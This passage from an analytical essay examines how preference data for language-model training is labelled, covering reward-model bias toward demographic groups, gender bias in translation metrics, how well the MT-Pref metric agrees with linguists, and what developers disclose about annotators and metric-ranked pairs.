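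The method may exaggerate how much these models hold opinions. Suppose a question has two answers, and one group splits 50–50 while another splits 90–10. A reward model that scores both answers equally gives each a share of 0.5, so its alignment is 1.0 with the first group and 0.6 with the second, although it favours neither answer. A group could therefore rank high because its members disagree. This would fit Elle's finding that groups with more extreme political views ranked low, and it could explain part of the consistency between models.

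Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the particular rankings may not hold for current reward models. The stereotype test doesn't depend on matching a group's spread of answers, and it is the stronger evidence that a model can reward something its developers would not knowingly choose.

### Gender in translation metrics

Translation metrics can also favour one kind of person over another. The English sentence "The engineer called" doesn't give the engineer's gender, but a translator working into German normally has to choose between "der Ingenieur", a man, and "die Ingenieurin", a woman. If the rest of the text doesn't indicate the gender either, a fair metric should score the two translations about equally.

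*Quality estimation* metrics score a translation without a reference translation to compare it with. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) reports significant gender bias in leading quality estimation metrics, even though their developers had optimised them to match human judgments. Earlier tests covered few occupations and languages, so Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) built *GAMBIT+*, a large test set of texts that mention a person's occupation but not their gender. It uses the same texts in every language, so researchers can compare the bias across occupations and languages. *FairQE* (2026) proposes reducing the bias with several cooperating AI agents.

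A metric-ranked pair leaves out the size of the score gap, so training on it can greatly amplify a small bias. If a metric gives the masculine version of a translation 0.84 and the feminine version 0.83, the masculine version is always preferred, unless the pipeline drops near-ties. Among 32 varied translations, gender would rarely be the only difference, so the effect would be weaker but would still favor masculine versions.

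A metric that scores word overlap with a reference translation would instead favour whichever gender the translator chose, and in an ambiguous sentence the translator may have guessed.

### Checking a metric against people

Developers can reply that asking people about every pair costs too much, and that checking the metric against people first is enough. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, ran such a check before building a translation dataset called MT-Pref. They had five systems translate 200 English texts into German and 200 Chinese texts into English. One professional linguist for each language pair rated all five translations of every text from 0 to 100.

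The researchers then compared several metrics with these ratings. They chose the average of two versions of xCOMET, both run without a reference translation. Its rank correlation with the linguists was 0.33 for German and 0.41 for Chinese. The translation it scored highest was also the linguist's top choice, or tied for it, 47.0 percent of the time for German and 48.7 percent for Chinese. Agrawal and colleagues call the correlations rather low.

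The two percentages are similar, but the chance rates behind them differ. The linguists often gave several translations the same top score. From the paper's counts, a random choice would have matched about 26 percent of the time for German and nearly 40 percent for Chinese. So the metric was clearly useful for German but only a little better than chance for Chinese. Google Translate's version was among the linguist's favourites for 114 of the 200 Chinese texts, so always choosing it would have matched the linguist more often than any of the metrics did.

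These figures probably understate the quality of the training pairs. MT-Pref pairs the best of up to six translations with the worst, and telling those two apart is easier than picking the best of several good ones. However, the linguists checked only two of the dataset's 18 translation directions. Each language pair also had only one linguist, so we can't tell how often a second would have agreed.

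The researchers also tested whether training moved the model towards the linguists' judgments. Before training, a seven-billion-parameter model gave a higher probability to the translation the linguist rated best than to the one rated worst in 53.25 percent of cases. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen translations raised this to 58.5 percent, and CPO, which also uses the rejected ones, raised it to 59.5 percent. The model therefore moved modestly towards the linguists' judgments, mostly without needing the rejected translations. Few papers on metric-ranked pairs offer such evidence. The researchers acknowledge that people still need to evaluate the new translations.

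So the defence works for the people and languages that developers have checked. The paper's title refers to "user preferences", but the people consulted were two linguists. A linguist may well judge accuracy better than an ordinary user, who often can't read the original. That would be a good reason to rely on linguists and to name them as the judges.

Whose judgment enters training matters much less for arithmetic, although people still choose the task and what counts as correct. If 130 pupils travel in buses that hold 40 each, whoever writes the checker could set the correct answer to 3.25 buses or 4. But other people can inspect that decision by reading the problem and the checker. Calling the resulting pairs "preferences" creates an additional problem here, because it makes a fact sound like somebody's opinion.

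### What developers disclose

Readers often can't find out who or what labelled the training data. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to examine public documents, up to August 2025, for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. Most described how annotators gave feedback, for instance by comparing two replies, but gave few details about how the companies selected and trained the annotators or what backgrounds the annotators had. It was often unclear who had decided what the models should aim for, and the companies rarely explained which aims take priority when they conflict. Chalkidis also found that the companies disclose less in recent documents about how they collected human feedback.

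Several of these questions apply only to companies that used annotators. A company that ranked its pairs with a metric would have nothing to report about hiring, but it could still report which metric it chose and why.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines five public datasets used for DPO and notes that most leading developers don't release their pairs. Only a few such datasets include scores from human annotators, and some give only a chosen and a rejected output, without indicating how much better the chosen one is. The five have quite different origins. For example, GPT-4 rated the outputs in UltraFeedback, while people rated those in HelpSteer.

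When the researchers scored the pairs with a separate reward model, the scores matched the recorded order in only 70 to 80 percent of them in four of the datasets. Djuhera and colleagues treat the mismatches as a sign of faulty labels. Some of the labels surely are faulty, but the reward model is also sometimes wrong, and both orders may be reasonable on a question of taste. They then used the model's scores, along with ratings of the prompts, to select pairs for a new dataset, UltraMix. It was 30 percent smaller than the best of the five, and models trained on it performed better. Its pairs are still called preferences, although a reward model's scores helped determine which human judgments were kept.

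A sufficient description of such data would let a reader trace each label back to its source. For metric-ranked pairs, it would state:

- what ranked the two outputs, and whether any person compared them;
- who wrote the known answers, and for what purpose;
- which version of the metric the developers used, and whose ratings it learned from, if any;
- how well it agreed with people on similar inputs, how many people took part, and how often a random choice would have agreed;
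- who chose the metric, its weights and the rule for ties, and on what grounds;
- whether the same metric, or a related one, also evaluated the finished model.

Most of this can be stated briefly. The 2025 radiology paper could have included this passage: "We used three metrics to score each generated report against a radiologist's report. We trained the model with weights from a fixed grid. No radiologist compared the generated reports or chose the weights."
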